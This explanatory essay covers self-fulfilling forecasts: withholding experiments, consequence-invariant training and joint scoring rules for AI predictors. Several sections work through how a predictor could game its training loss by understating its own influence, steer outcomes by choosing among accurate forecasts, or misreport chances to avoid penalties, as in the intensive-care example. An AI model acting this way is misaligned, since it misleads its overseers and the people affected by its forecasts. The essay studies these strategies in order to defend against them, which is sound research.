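| Shift in probability | Forecasts per group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 98 | 4 years |
| 10 points | about 390 | 15 years |
| 5 points | about 1,570 | 60 years |
| 2 points | about 9,800 | 377 years |

The rule favors forecasts with little influence, and small influence takes the most data to measure. A service that makes separate forecasts for thousands of patients could detect a shift of 2 points. A newspaper that publishes a forecast about one bank could not, because the forecast counts as one case even if a million people read it. The newspaper can't treat the bank's customers as separate cases, because they react to one another.

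Withholding a smaller share of forecasts makes the experiment longer. If the service withholds one in ten rather than half, the number of withheld forecasts needed to detect a 2-point shift falls from 9,800 to about 5,450, but the total number of forecasts needed rises from 19,600 to about 54,500.

Choosing between two forecasts can also take more data than showing that one of them has an influence. In the bank example, publishing 10 percent lowers the chance of a run from 30 percent to 10 percent, and detecting this would take about 59 forecasts per group. But the rule selects 10 percent only if the baseline is below 35 percent. Showing that a baseline of 30 percent is below 35 percent would take about 700 withheld forecasts, all for banks in a similar position.

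### Leaks between questions

The experiment fails if people learn the withheld forecast another way, such as by rephrasing the question. Rubi and Johannes note that this would also contaminate the data that a counterfactual predictor learns from. Armstrong and O'Rorke warn against asking a second predictor an erased question. The first predictor may predict this and would then forecast what happens when people read the second one's answer.

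Leaks cause influence to be underestimated. Suppose a bank has a 40 percent chance of a run without a forecast, and the newspaper normally publishes 10 percent. If customers can work out the withheld forecast half the time from a forecast of the bank's share price, runs will occur about 25 percent of the time when the forecast is withheld. The measured influence is then 15 points instead of 30. The rule would select 60 percent with the true baseline of 40, but it selects 10 percent with the measured baseline of 25. Leaks move the estimated baseline closer to whatever the newspaper already publishes, which makes the rule more likely to keep that forecast.

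One remedy is to withhold all closely related forecasts together. But if one coin toss covers twenty related questions, their outcomes may provide little more information than a single case would.

### Learning the response to other forecasts

Withholding forecasts reveals the baseline, but not what would happen if people read a different forecast. For example, Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company earns u if nobody reads the forecast, and 0.7u + 0.6p if people read a forecast of p. The network learned only from erased forecasts, which nobody read, and its error on those fell to zero. If a company would earn 6 without a forecast, the network therefore predicts 6, and the company earns 7.8 once that forecast is published.

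The only self-consistent forecast for this company is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. But nobody could find that number from the record, because the trained network always publishes u and profits are always 1.3u. The record would be the same if any forecast raised profits to 1.3u, whatever number it contained, and the self-consistent forecast would then be 7.8. Erased forecasts cannot distinguish these two possibilities, because they reveal only u. Publishing 7 instead of 6 would distinguish them, since the company would earn 8.4 if profits depend on the number published and 7.8 if they do not.

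In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in general that if the same information about a case always leads to the same prediction, the data cannot separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of that information. They also prove that if the predictions include some randomness, the response to every prediction within the range the randomness covers can be learned from the data.

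They tested this on census data about incomes, to which they added simulated effects of predictions. They trained a second model, usually on 200,000 samples, to predict outcomes from both a person's characteristics and the original prediction, and then changed the model that made the original predictions. Without random noise in the original predictions, the second model did worse than one that ignored predictions. With even a little noise, it did as well as a model trained on data from the new situation.

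But a small part of the simulated response in the noise test was enough to reveal the rest because the response was a straight line. The bank's response map is a curve, so if the newspaper varied its forecast slightly around 10 percent, it would learn only that the slope there is 0.4. A straight line with that slope meets the diagonal only at 10 percent, so the newspaper would miss the accurate forecasts of 60 and 90 percent. To find them, it would have to publish very different numbers, such as 70 percent. That forecast would raise the chance of a run to 71.8 percent, so the experiment could cause the runs it was meant to study.

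Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give a similar example from lending, where random credit predictions would mean random interest rates, which regulation does not allow. They also describe two methods that need no deliberate randomness. One works when the predictor is more complicated than the direct link between people's characteristics and their outcomes. The other uses predictions that come in steps. If a newspaper rounds forecasts to the nearest ten, banks with estimated risks of 14.9 and 15.1 percent are almost identical but receive forecasts of 10 and 20, so any sudden difference in their outcomes is due to the forecast. Both methods assume that the effect of the prediction adds to the effect of everything else, but a bank in trouble may well react more strongly to a forecast than a healthy one.

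The map can be less accurate in some regions than in others. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe POI-Boost, a method by Kim and Perdomo that learns the map well in the regions that matter for finding the best predictor. For the minimal-influence rule, the map would need to be accurate around the fixed points, but the forecaster would first have to know roughly where those points are.

Testing forecasts on a small group can give misleading results. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions that affect both a sample, such as an app's current users, and the wider population. In the worst case, the sample makes the predictions come true while the population makes them false. A newspaper that tested a forecast on loyal subscribers might conclude that it was self-fulfilling when it would be self-defeating for everyone else. The paper also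 finds a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, which is a practical reason to prefer forecasts with little influence.

### In the training loss or outside it?

Once the designers have estimates of influence, they could apply the rule during training by adding the estimated influence to the predictor's loss. But training would then depend on the effects of the predictor's forecasts, and a predictor that also supplies the estimates could lower its loss by understating its influence.

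A predictor may be able to understate its influence with very little penalty. Suppose it publishes 10 percent for a bank with a 30 percent baseline, and its loss includes k times the gap between 10 percent and its own estimate of the baseline. The newspaper withholds one forecast in a hundred, and the estimate receives a Brier score only on those occasions. Lowering the estimate from 30 to 10 percent adds 0.0004 to the average Brier penalty and removes 0.2k from the influence penalty. For any k of 0.004 or more, the predictor minimizes its loss by reporting a baseline of exactly 10 percent, which makes its influence appear to be zero.

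The alternative is to leave the predictor to answer questions and put the rule in a separate program. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* calls this program a scaffold. With the minimal-influence rule, it could handle the bank in five steps:

1. It asks the predictor for the chance of a run if the newspaper published 0 percent, then 1 percent, and so on up to 100.
2. It compares each answer with the forecast in the question. The answer is higher than the forecast below 10 percent, lower between 10 and 60, higher between 60 and 90, and lower above 90. The accurate forecasts are at the three points where this changes.
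3. It asks for the chance of a run if the newspaper published nothing, and gets 30 percent.
4. It calculates influences of 20, 30 and 60 points, and selects 10 percent.
5. The guardrail checks the forecast for harm, and the scaffold publishes or withholds it.

Bengio and colleagues do not propose step 4, but the minimal-influence rule could be one of the scaffold's audited criteria.

The questions in step 1 are about setting the forecast from outside, so Bengio and colleagues require that a hypothetical forecast change the predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past. To teach the predictor to do this, they suggest creating small, artificial situations where predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. For real forecasts that nobody has tried, the predictor must rely on causal patterns learned from the past.

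The search becomes harder with more outcomes. A yes-or-no event needs 101 questions in step 1, but an event with five possible outcomes has about 4.6 million possible forecasts in whole percentages. A practical scaffold would have to search selectively and might miss an accurate forecast. If it missed the forecast of 10 percent in the bank example, it would publish 60 percent.

### What consequence-invariant training rules out

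A separate scaffold helps less if training has already given the predictor a preference among outcomes. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning it must not favor a predictor because of what its forecasts would bring about. For example, developers must not release two versions and keep the one whose forecasts prove more accurate, because those forecasts may have made the world more predictable. Developers may use observations made after release, including the results of a withholding experiment, only as ordinary data for a later training run.

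The formal definition of consequence invariance uses relabelings of the future, such as swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss. A relabeling counts if it leaves the past unchanged and preserves all the predictor's initial probabilities. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats every predictor and its relabeled version the same way. Such training can't favor a predictor for bringing about heads, because it would have to favor the relabeled version equally for bringing about tails.

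Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk. A marker on a number line moves one step left or right at a time, and the chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, within limits of 25 and 75 percent. Every forecast between those limits is therefore accurate, so a predictor could steer the marker by choosing among them. To keep the marker near 5, it would forecast a likely step to the right at both 2 and −2. But the walk is symmetric around 0, so a consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts a likely step to the right at 2 must forecast an equally likely step to the left at −2, and therefore cannot steer toward 5 from every position.

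The predictor can still steer toward 0, which is its own mirror image. Suppose it forecasts a 75 percent chance of a step toward 0 from everywhere else, and 50 percent for each direction at 0 itself. These forecasts are accurate, and in the long run they keep the marker within two steps of 0 about 93 percent of the time. If a fair coin decided each move instead, the marker would typically be about 100 steps away after 10,000 moves. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also say that the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, which they do not analyze, and that the formal property is hard to test from outside.

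The minimal-influence rule would close this particular gap. If the marker is equally likely to move left or right when nobody publishes a forecast, the rule always selects 50 percent, and the marker wanders as it would have without a predictor.

Invariant training does not guarantee an invariant predictor. A partly trained predictor will make errors, and these may favor one side by accident. Even if the scaffold applies the rule correctly, slightly biased answers can change the result when two forecasts are almost equally far from the baseline.

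### Forecasts that leave nothing to choose

A forecaster can sometimes avoid the choice by making forecasts conditional on what people do. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which forecasts temperatures for several levels of pollution.

The forecaster may still have a reason to lie. In another of their examples, a decision maker chooses whichever of two options has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50 and 25 percent. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the decision maker chooses the first option, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 20 percent for the first option and 25 percent for the second, the decision maker chooses the second, and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. The false forecast isn't penalized because the first option is never tried.

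Boeken and colleagues can remove this reward by scoring only the gap between forecasts and outcomes. If an option with a forecast of f succeeds in a share s of n cases, their estimate of the squared gap is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The second term removes the part of the gap that chance alone would produce. The forecaster then gains nothing by steering people toward predictable options. But the formula needs at least two cases for each option, so it does not work for a one-off decision.

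Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* uses competition instead. Two or more predictors forecast the result of every option, and each one's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A predictor gains nothing by making the outcome easier to forecast, because doing so raises the others' accuracy as much as its own.

Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. One group of patients has a 90 percent risk without extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. A single predictor that reports one number gets its best score by reporting exactly 70 percent, so these patients don't get the extra care. Asking it for the risk both with and without extra care does not help, because it can report that extra care would raise the risk above 90 percent. If there are two competing predictors, one might report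 a 95 percent risk with extra care while the other reports the true 20 percent. The hospital acts on the more favorable forecast for each option, so it provides the care. Under the Brier score, the accurate predictor then scores better than the other by 0.56 on average.

Hudson proves that with this decision rule, the hospital makes the best choice in every equilibrium (a situation where no predictor could do better by changing only its own report). Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

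*Joint Scoring Rules* also tests the idea in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Hudson deliberately rewarded predictors for influencing the decision during training. Without competition, their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, while the decision maker's results stopped improving. When predictors competed under zero-sum scoring, both kept improving. A second test began with a predictor that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed more of the manipulation, and removed it faster, than just ending the reward for it.

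The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities and that a forecast cannot affect the outcome once the decision maker has acted. The second assumption can fail if the options are too broad. Hudson describes a diner who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes. A predictor could still influence what the diner orders, for example by suggesting that the meal will be disappointing so that they choose something cheap. More detailed options reduce this influence, and the decision maker can search them by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

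More detail does not help when the forecast influences a crowd. Suppose a government can guarantee the bank's deposits, which would reduce the chance of a run to 2 percent whatever the newspaper prints. Without a guarantee, customers react to the newspaper as before, so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all still accurate. If the government pays for a guarantee only when the forecast without one is above 50 percent, it does nothing after a forecast of 10 but steps in after a forecast of 90, and nobody finds out whether 90 was right. Neither conditional forecasts nor joint scoring determines which of the three to publish. The minimal-influence rule could, using the chance of a run with neither a guarantee nor a forecast as its baseline. If that chance is 30 percent, the rule selects 10 because it is the closest of the three.
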